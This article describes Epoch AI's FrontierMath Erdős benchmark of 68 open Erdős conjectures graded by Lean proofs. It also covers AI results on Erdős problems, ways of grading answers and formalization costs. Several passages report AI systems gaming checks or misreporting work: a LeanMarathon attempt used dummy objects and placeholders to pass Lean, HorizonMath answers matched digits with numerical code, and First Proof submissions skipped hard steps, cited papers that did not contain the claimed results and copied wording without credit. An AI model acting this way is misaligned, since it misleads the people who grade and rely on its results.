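# FrontierMath Erdős: Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems

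## Erdős problems, AI, and the case for a controlled test

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems can settle unsolved questions in mathematics. It consists of 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or made popular, all of them open in August 2026. To resolve a conjecture, an AI system must prove either it or its negation in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof, without human help and within a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose the conjectures, and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built the evaluation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reported scores for five models. One model had resolved two conjectures, and the other four had resolved none.

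### Erdős and erdosproblems.com

For most of the twentieth century Erdős was a leading figure in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and in combinatorics, the study of discrete structures such as networks and families of sets. He owned almost nothing and lived out of a suitcase for years at a time. He posed thousands of questions in his papers and letters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). For many of them he offered a prize from his own money, ranging from $10 to $10,000 according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, and since his death a foundation in Iowa has promised to honour these prizes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, explains that the size of a prize reflected how important or difficult Erdős thought the question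 was.

Erdős problems therefore vary widely in importance. Some have become central to whole subfields, while others attracted hardly any attention for decades and were then solved with modest effort.

Bloom began cataloguing Erdős's problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved. He put a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com, and chose the most sensible reading where Erdős's wording was ambiguous. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where hobbyists and professional mathematicians began working on the problems together. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark, the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

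The site lists a problem as "open" when Bloom knows of no solution, though one may exist. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of the proofs were already years old.

### AI solutions up to August 2026

Language models were first useful on the site as search tools. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI had helped to settle around 100 Erdős problems, at first by finding existing results. It was easy to mistake an existing proof for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of #333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He announced it as the first Erdős problem that a model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled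 the question.

The pair's next success held up. On 4 January 2026 they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. The model proved a tightened version of the problem, and Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean and repaired some small errors. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that the AI had worked "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he also said that many of the easier Erdős problems had never received serious study, so a problem could be on the list for fifty years without mathematicians having tried hard to solve it.

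In April, GPT-5.4 Pro found a solution to #1196 in about 80 minutes after Price, who has no mathematics degree, gave it the problem. #1196 concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no member divides another. Nature (2026) reported that the strategy surprised specialists who had worked on the problem. Tao saw in it a previously undescribed connection between how integers break up into factors and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their present state. He thought this connection was more valuable than the answer to the problem itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

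The unit distance conjecture, #90, was a much more significant problem. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured an upper limit only slightly above *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had constructed arrangements that exceed this limit. The model was general-purpose, as *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes, and it drew on algebraic number theory, a field that nobody had successfully applied to the question. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and restated it more readably. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the most prestigious journal in the field.

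On 1 August OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Three of the results answered questions posed by Erdős, including #146 and #183, both from graph theory. Adamczewski and Bloom group these two with #90 as famous problems with a long history of papers and partial results, and they call the solutions a watershed. Their judgement carries some weight because Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website as a yardstick for AI. He estimated that AI had produced roughly three to five solutions at this level up to August 2026.

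### What the record leaves out

The mathematics is not in doubt, but it is harder to tell from these results how capable AI systems are in general. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) objected that most of the evidence was not gathered "under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom divide his objection into four weaknesses (reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination) and add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models.

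Reporting bias comes first: "successes are announced and failures are not", in Tao's words. The few counts that do include failures give a sober picture. In January Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* put the success rate in it at one to two percent, mostly on easier problems. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems, about 2.5 percent. OpenAI published no such count for its ten results of August. It did give a cost, less than $2,000 for each, and the software developer Simon Willison saw the gap at once. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog note on the announcement of the same name, remarked that there was no news of how many other problems had consumed $2,000 without a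 solution. (In October OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to obtain 372 solutions, but not which ones had failed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).)

A cost per solution means little unless it includes the failed attempts. DeepMind reported a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". If that was the cost of one attempt, each of the nine solutions cost about forty times as much, or around $10,000.

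It is just as hard to tell from a finished proof how much people contributed. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word the question as if it were easier than it was. Price also pasted each answer into a fresh chat for checking until he had something that looked workable. Neither technique supplies a mathematical idea, but both affect the outcome. For #1196, people also did substantial work after the model answered. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts how Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, and Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, turned the answer into a readable proof. A group of eight, including Tao, expanded it into a paper. Companies have mostly not published the prompts behind their internal results, so outsiders cannot tell how far an expert steered the search.

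Contamination means that the solution, or much of it, was already in the literature and so in the model's training data. Problem #333 is a clear example. In January a DeepMind-led team ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open, and found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. Reproducing a known proof is at one end, and recombining known techniques, as much legitimate research does, is towards the other. Even experts can disagree about where a given solution belongs.

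Each of the headline results paired a different model with a different problem. Nobody can tell from them whether GPT-5.4 Pro solved #1196 in April because it was the first model able to, or because Price happened to try the problem then.

A fixed test can remedy four of the five. If the testers choose the problems in advance and publish every result, the failures are on record. A fixed, published budget shows the cost. If the model works alone, inside software that anyone can inspect, no expert can steer it. If every model gets the same problems under the same conditions, their scores are comparable. But the test doesn't show what a company tries in private, or how often.

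Rules about budgets or supervision cannot prevent contamination, because they cannot remove a proof from a model's memory. Adamczewski and Bloom address this through their choice of problems. If a conjecture is open, the literature contains no complete solution for a model to reproduce. The case of #333 shows that a problem listed as open may already have been solved, but an overlooked solution is much less likely for a prominent problem that specialists have worked on for decades, and Bloom chose mainly problems of that sort. This protection is also temporary, because published solutions will eventually enter the training data of new models.

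Tao's list contained one more item, "non-scientific incentives", which Epoch AI's list omits. An outside tester removes some of these incentives, since the company that built a model no longer decides which results to show. Whether it removes all of them depends on who pays the tester and who supplies the model.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

If no answer is known in advance, a person or a program has to judge whether a proposed proof is right. The benchmark uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) calls Lean the proof assistant most widely adopted by mathematicians. Here is a complete Lean theorem, with its proof, stating that the sum of two even numbers is even.

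```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and lists its assumptions: *a* and *b* are natural numbers (ℕ), *a* is even, and *b* is even. The labels `ha` and `hb` let the proof refer to the last two assumptions. The claim that *a* + *b* is even comes after the colon, and everything after `:=` is the proof.

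A number *a* is even if *a* = *r* + *r* for some number *r*. The first step of the proof gets such an *r* from the assumption that *a* is even, and the second gets an *s* with *b* = *s* + *s* from the assumption that *b* is even. The last line uses *r* + *s* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. The remaining equation, *a* + *b* = (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), is proved by `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers.

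The definition of "even" comes from Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems built by Lean's users. Mathlib already contains this theorem, so an experienced user would replace the three lines of proof with a short reference to it. When a proof needs something that Mathlib lacks, its author has to supply it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relies on a deep result that Mathlib lacked, according to Epoch AI.

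Lean turns a proof like the one above into a much longer chain of elementary steps. Its kernel, the core of the program, then checks each step. A mistake in `omega` could produce a faulty chain, but the kernel would reject it. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people can audit it. A proof that passes and uses no unproved assumption "cannot be wrong unless the checker is wrong", according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

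The kernel checks the proof of a statement as written, but not whether the statement is what its writer meant. Suppose the theorem above also assumed that *a* is smaller than itself. No number satisfies this, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would also accept a proof that *a* + *b* is odd. If an open conjecture is misstated, a model could prove something true but worthless. People therefore still have to check the statements, even if they never read the proofs.

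### Epoch AI, its funders and OpenAI

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, collects data on AI development, measures what models can do and forecasts their effects. Donations provide most of its funding. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving is the largest donor listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, having given $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October. The page also lists engagements with companies whose models Epoch AI tests, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and discloses that Epoch AI holds part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

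The tie to OpenAI has caused trouble before. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the older benchmark that the Erdős test is named after, which has four tiers of difficult problems with known answers. Epoch AI describes the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it has all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to disclose the sponsorship, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the sponsorship. OpenAI also has 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

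Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that this access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and clearly name their funders when releasing them.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids the worst of this by design, because there was no answer key to share and anyone can access the conjectures and the testing software. The older test was also becoming less useful for measuring the best models. The model that resolved the two conjectures scored 98% on Tier 4, according to its release page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

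Epoch AI tested that model before its release and disclosed less about this test. The announcement puts the computing cost at roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run and over $220,000 including further, unscored attempts with the same model. Neither the announcement nor the paper states who paid, whether OpenAI charged for the model, or what conditions came with early access. The list of funders has no entry for the project. The July grant for computing would have covered the whole sum, but nothing links it to this benchmark. If Epoch AI paid out of its general funds, there was no sponsor to name, but it could have cleared this up by saying so.

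The conditions of access matter more than the money. In 2025 Sevilla was still undecided about testing models before release, because he feared confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned. Any agreement over GPT-6 Astra evidently allowed Epoch AI to publish unfavorable results, since it reported the model's 66 failures along with its two successes. It is not on record whether OpenAI could review the results before publication.

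## How answers to unsolved problems can be graded

Most mathematics benchmarks, including the older FrontierMath, have an answer key to compare responses with. Nobody can write one for an open problem, and a model's own assurance that it has found a proof is weak evidence. Benchmark builders have tried three alternatives: asking for an object that a program can check, sending written proofs to expert referees, and requiring a proof in a formal language such as Lean.

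### Objects that a program can check

Some open problems ask for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties, rather than a proof. Such an object can be very hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) call this difference the generator–verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, and built the HorizonMath benchmark around it. HorizonMath had 101 problems when Adamczewski and Bloom described it and now has 113, including ten with known solutions for calibration.

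One of the open ones concerns Latin squares. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid of ten symbols in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and each column. Two squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Here are two orthogonal squares of order 3, with the combined grid on the right:

```text
0 1 2      0 1 2      00 11 22
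1 2 0      2 0 1      12 20 01
2 0 1      1 2 0      21 02 10
```

Mathematicians found orthogonal pairs of Latin squares of order 10 in 1959, but nobody knows whether three squares of that order can all be orthogonal to one another. The HorizonMath task is to produce three such squares. The checking program examines 60 rows and columns and 300 pairs of symbols, which takes a fraction of a second. Finding the squares is much harder, since there are about 10³⁷ Latin squares of order 10 to choose from.

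Epoch AI has a benchmark of the same type, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with about 50 problems from working mathematicians. Each problem has its own verifier, a program that checks answers. *FrontierMath*, the article that launched the pilot version, gives the example of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a pattern of symmetry called the Mathieu group M₂₃. A program can quickly test any given polynomial for this symmetry, but no known technique, including large-scale search, can find one that has it.

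For the Latin squares, passing the check is as good as a proof. Most research questions don't fit this format, because they ask whether something holds for all numbers or all graphs, and no single object can show that it does. Epoch AI concedes in *About FrontierMath*, the benchmark's page of questions and answers, that its problems lean towards constructions and that AI may turn out to be especially good at those. When a problem calls for a construction that works for every whole number, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm instead and runs it on large numbers for which nobody yet has a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm always works.

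Most HorizonMath problems have a similar weakness. The solver must find an exact formula for a constant that mathematicians can so far only compute numerically, and the program accepts a formula that agrees with the computed value to 20 digits, or to fewer where fewer are known. Numbers can agree that closely without being equal. For example, *e* raised to the power π√163 differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree to 29 significant digits. Such coincidences are rare, and one of the formulas that GPT-5.4 Pro found matches its target to 140 digits. A mathematician would ask for a derivation, and Wang and colleagues sketch one for that formula.

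A model can also match the digits without finding a formula, for instance by submitting code that computes the constant numerically. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that use forbidden operations. This screen rejected 50 numerically correct answers from one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro, while the best score on the whole benchmark was 13 out of 113 problems, including seven calibration problems. The results depend heavily on the screen, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can wrongly accept or reject answers.

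Hand-written verifiers can fail too. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity", as Adamczewski and Bloom recount.

Even a flawless verifier can only confirm that a submitted construction works, not that no construction exists. If no three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 exist, every model will score zero on that task, even one that proves they don't exist. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of its open problems have no solution of the required form. A perfect system's score might therefore top out anywhere from 60% to 90%. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark, because it retires each problem once someone solves it. It records which problems have been solved but doesn't rank models on a fixed set.

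### Written proofs and expert referees

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, applies this method to AI. Its contributors have already solved the problems but have not published the solutions, so the problems are not fully open. A model's proof may differ from the contributor's, so experts have to read it.

The project began in February 2026 with *First Proof* (2026), ten research questions that anyone could try for a week. The organisers did not supervise or grade the attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers took control of both supervision and grading.

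The organisers asked for problems that had arisen in the contributors' own research, with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models, under an arrangement that prevented the models' operators from keeping the data. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the test. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams had built around public models. Each system received all ten problems together and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human input. One system lost an answer to a technical fault, which left 39 submissions.

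Thirty referees, three for each problem, graded the proofs in early June. They saw each submission under a random animal name, and at least two referees reported on each one. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection, and the first two counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but that figure combines all four systems, and each system may have solved fewer.

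The referees' reports include much information that a score leaves out. On a problem about randomly driven differential equations, one system found a correct approach that differed from the contributor's and impressed the referees. In other cases, referees found that systems worked through the routine steps carefully but glossed over the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording and even labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that this would have counted as plagiarism in a human author.

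All this takes a lot of expert time and has to be repeated for every new system. Even careful readers can miss errors. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that several mathematicians had been checking the proof intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which Wiles needed a year to repair.

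AI graders could reduce the work of grading, but someone has to test them first. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from the First Proof referee reports. Only three of the test's 16 proofs are correct, so it gives little evidence of how often a grader would reject a correct proof.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that the scoring in First Proof's third round, in October, took into account the effort of reading a wrong proof. It warns against pooling the results with those of the second round. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or better counted as correct. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a harness called ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. A pre-release version of Astra resolved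 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures. The conditions differed, but the gap is so wide that the Erdős conjectures must be much harder for Astra than research problems with short known proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom had already suspected that First Proof's problems might not challenge current systems enough.

Referees could also grade answers to harder problems, as nine mathematicians did for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. But that was a single proof of great interest, and each model tested on a benchmark of 68 conjectures can produce dozens of long, doubtful manuscripts.

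### Formal proofs of a conjecture or its negation

Submissions to FrontierMath Erdős are checked in Lean with a program called Comparator. A solution can take any form, as long as Lean can express the question. The same checker works for every problem, and no referee has to read failed attempts. A model can't skip a hard step by calling it standard, because Lean's kernel would reject a proof with that gap.

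A false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can prove its negation. GPT-6 Astra did this for Problem #74, one of its two successes. The conjecture is that graphs with a certain combination of properties always exist, and the model proved that in some cases they do not. A test that required the model to produce such a graph could not have credited this proof.

Some tasks might still be impossible, because a statement can be independent of a system of axioms, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. The classic example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of their conjectures could be independent of Lean's axioms. They mention this possibility specifically for #508, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane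 so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Nobody has quantified this risk, but it is probably much smaller than the 10–40% that Epoch AI estimates for its other benchmark, since mathematicians have found few natural questions about whole numbers or finite graphs that the usual axioms cannot settle.

The conjecture must also be expressible with the definitions in Mathlib, or with a few short additions. This excludes questions from fields whose basic concepts nobody has yet put into Lean. Erdős's problems are less affected than most because he tended to ask about whole numbers, graphs and points in the plane.

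The verdict is also much less detailed than a referee's. It doesn't reflect whether a proof is original, readable or properly credited, and a nearly complete proof scores the same as no proof. Reductions also get no credit. For example, the benchmark would record a failure if a model showed that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a notorious open question about a simple rule for generating numbers, even though many mathematicians would consider that result definitive.

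Epoch AI had decided against using Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026, less than two months before the Erdős benchmark. It wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean, and it feared that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs. It also thought a benchmark should separate mathematical ability from the ability to formalize. Epoch AI noted that it is very hard to predict how much work a formal proof will take when nobody knows what the proof will look like.

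### How long a formal proof can get

The unit distance conjecture is an extreme case. OpenAI's 18-page disproof takes 1.2 million lines of Lean, or about 67,000 lines per page. Researchers call the ratio of a formal proof's size to that of the written original its de Bruijn factor. A factor of 4 is typical and 10 is not unusual, according to *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026). At 45 lines to a page, the factor for the disproof would be close to 1,500. This comparison is rough because researchers normally measure the factor on compressed text.

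The main cause is that Mathlib lacked the necessary background. lean-eval's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry on a public leaderboard for formalization, outlines the argument. The argument constructs an infinite tower of number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions, and turns them into arrangements of points in the plane. It uses theorems associated with Golod and Shafarevich to show that the tower never ends. A written proof can cite these theorems in a line, but a complete Lean version has to prove them too.

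The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized the disproof in 14,831 lines by assuming two of the cited results without proof. A rival system, Aleph Prover, needed about 33,000 lines with the same assumptions. The complete version is 36 times as long as Aleph Prover's. Some of the difference may be style, since machines vary in how wordy their Lean is, but most of it probably comes from the background proofs that the shorter versions leave out. Neither shorter version would count in FrontierMath Erdős, which doesn't allow submissions to assume results without proof.

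Without that background, a system may be unable to complete a proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an automated attempt at the same disproof, under rules that prohibited extra assumptions. Because Mathlib contained almost none of the required number theory, the system defined a dummy object to stand in for a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code because it was internally consistent, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. The attempt stalled at the later geometric steps, which required an actual number field.

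The effort required depends on the proof as well as on the problem. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a complete Lean version. Erdős had conjectured that *n* points have at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) unit distances for some constant *C*. Alpöge's argument shows that the number can exceed this bound for every *C*, while OpenAI's gives the stronger result of *n*^(1 + δ) for a fixed positive δ. A test that required only a disproof of the conjecture would give both results the same credit.

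A model in FrontierMath Erdős has $300 to both find a proof and formalize it. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores may therefore "substantially underestimate mathematical ability." They don't report how many failed attempts included a correct informal argument, so the size of the effect is unknown. Working in Lean can also help a model. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partial formal proofs to test its ideas as it works, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

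### Cheaper formalization in late 2026

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August all came with Lean proofs (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). In September OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify in Lean a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that the same work would take people 132,800 hours. Cook started from an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and assumed that a research paper is 20 times harder. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between people's working hours and elapsed time on computers, so it doesn't measure money saved. Still, no plausible correction to the estimate would make human verification competitive.

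Anthropic has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem twice, which allows a closer comparison. In August, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete Lean proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure a model's work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents, using an early version of Anthropic's newest model, finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Their proof was one-seventh as long and used a third as many tokens.

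The fall from 11 days to little more than one overstates the progress, since the second team was far larger. The drop in tokens is a better measure, but the second team also had a head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements that outlined the proof, along with the definitions those statements required and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It is impossible to tell from the two runs how much of the saving came from the better model and how much from this preparation.

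The hardest part was again a result that Wiles could take from the literature, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had estimated the chance of completing it at below 1%, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). About 750 agents eventually worked on it together, split it into 2,418 smaller tasks and finished 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

Work on this scale is far beyond the budget of FrontierMath Erdős. Even the second run used about two billion output tokens, which would fit within $300 only if they cost no more than 15 cents per million, a small fraction of the price of leading models. A smaller experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the benchmark's conditions. In three days, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, a major result in number theory which states that every sufficiently large odd number is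 the sum of three primes. This suggests that an attempt at an Erdős problem could succeed even if it required formalizing a missing prerequisite of similar size.

In the Fermat and Vinogradov projects, however, the agents were formalizing proofs that mathematicians already had. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He called Anthropic's result an extraordinary achievement but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A model working on an open conjecture has no such proof to follow, and most of the money spent running it may go to ideas that fail.

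The new formal proofs will also take time to help other systems. According to Anthropic's technical account, the first Fermat proof is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept", and agents in FrontierMath Erdős have to build on Mathlib. For now, any gain on the benchmark has to come from models formalizing more efficiently on their own, so scores could rise without any improvement in the models' mathematical ideas. To tell better formalization from better ideas, experts would have to read the informal arguments in the failed attempts, work the formal test was designed to avoid.

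## How the 68 conjectures were chosen

A score on the benchmark is informative only if the problems are well chosen. Bloom's website, with its 652 open problems, was an obvious source, but Bloom had criticised using the site to measure AI.

### Bloom's objection to his own list

He complained that the problems differ enormously in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone has put into them. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of those solved by AI were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until they appeared on the website. Small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Tao had warned in January that the difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", The Decoder reported. He estimated that AI tools could then solve only one or two percent of the open problems with minimal human help.

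According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled #1089 without the paper's author realizing it. In the same article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have broader implications. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Nature that the solution of #1196 in April was "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions of the preceding months.

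A count of solved problems is therefore a poor measure of progress. Even DeepMind's May result, 9 out of 353, is less clear than it looks. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were all the Erdős statements that people had by then written in Lean for a public library, including separate parts and variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved.

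When Bloom started the website, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems", as he wrote in a blog post that Quanta Magazine quotes. The benchmark is his attempt to pick out that core by hand. He had already said, in a comment that Epoch AI published with FrontierMath: Open Problems, that he hoped properly curated benchmarks of formalized conjectures would soon appear.

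### The selection rules

Epoch AI asked Bloom for his favourite unsolved Erdős problems, and he chose those he thought were the most difficult and interesting. His one firm condition was that a solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field.

The condition applies whether the conjecture turns out to be true or false. This matters because a model can succeed by proving the negation. Some conjectures would be important if true but could be false for an uninteresting reason, and a model that found that reason would earn full credit.

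Bloom had no target number and did not exclude problems for being too hard. He ended up with 65 numbered problems, almost exactly a tenth of those open. Each contributes one conjecture, except #508, which contributes three, and #713, which contributes two, for a total of 68. Because he set no limit on difficulty, nobody knows what score is achievable. The benchmark may include both problems that are one good idea away from a solution and problems that will stay open for a century, and it counts them the same.

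Some entries on the website contain several questions. Bloom then chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually, though not always, the hardest. Adamczewski and Bloom give #138, #208 and #812 as examples:

- #138 concerns the van der Waerden numbers. *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to *N* with two colours, some *k* equally spaced numbers have the same colour. The chosen conjecture is that *W*(*k*) eventually outgrows *cᵏ* for every constant *c*.
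- #208 concerns square-free numbers, which have no repeated prime factor. For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is square-free and 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not. The chosen conjecture limits the gap between one square-free number *s* and the next: for every ε > 0, however small, the gap is at most a constant times *s*^ε.
- #812 concerns the Ramsey numbers. *R*(*n*) is the smallest number of people among whom there must be either *n* who all know each other or *n* who are all strangers. The chosen conjecture is that, from some point on, each Ramsey number exceeds the one before it by at least a fixed percentage.

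The choice of which version of a problem to use can affect whether it is still open. DeepMind's agent had already resolved a variant of #138 that Erdős also posed, but the question Bloom chose was still open in August.

### What the list contains

The paper's appendix lists the conjectures in order of their numbers on the website. The table below groups them roughly by subject, although several would fit in more than one row.

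| Subject | Conjectures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, divisors, powers and digits | 21 | Erdős–Straus (#242), odd covering systems (#7) |
| Graphs, hypergraphs and families of sets | 18 | Sunflowers (#20), Erdős–Sós (#548) |
| Sums, products and patterns in sets of whole numbers | 16 | Sum–product (#52), Sidon sets (#30) |
| Points, lines and distances | 10 | Happy ending (#107), Hadwiger–Nelson (#508) |
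| Finite projective planes | 2 | Possible sizes of such planes (#723) |
| Measure theory | 1 | Erdős similarity problem (#120) |

More than half of the conjectures, 37 of 68, are about whole numbers. Many of the best-known ones need little background.

The **Erdős–Straus conjecture (#242)** is that for every whole number *n* greater than 2, 4/*n* is a sum of three different fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A single *n* without such a sum would disprove the conjecture.

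**Odd covering systems (#7).** A covering system is a finite collection of rules of the form "all numbers that leave remainder *a* when divided by *m*" that together catch every whole number. The divisors *m*, called moduli, must be different from one another. *The Odd Covering Problem and Its Relatives, Part I*, a set of seminar notes, gives this example with the moduli 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12:

```text
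remainder 0 on division by 2      0  2  4  6  8  10
remainder 2 on division by 3      2  5  8  11
remainder 1 on division by 4      1  5  9
remainder 1 on division by 6      1  7
remainder 3 on division by 12     3
```

The numbers from 0 to 11 all appear on the right, and the pattern repeats every 12 numbers, so the system covers every integer. Four of its five rules have even moduli. The conjecture is that a covering system exists in which every modulus is odd and greater than 1.

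**Sum–product (#52).** This conjecture concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a finite set of whole numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture is that no large set has both few sums and few products. Specifically, for every ε > 0, a set of *n* numbers has at least a constant times *n*^(2 − ε) different sums or that many different products. In 2026 four mathematicians, including Bloom, disproved the corresponding claim for real numbers, using techniques related to OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine, their result does not settle the version for whole numbers, which is the one in the benchmark.

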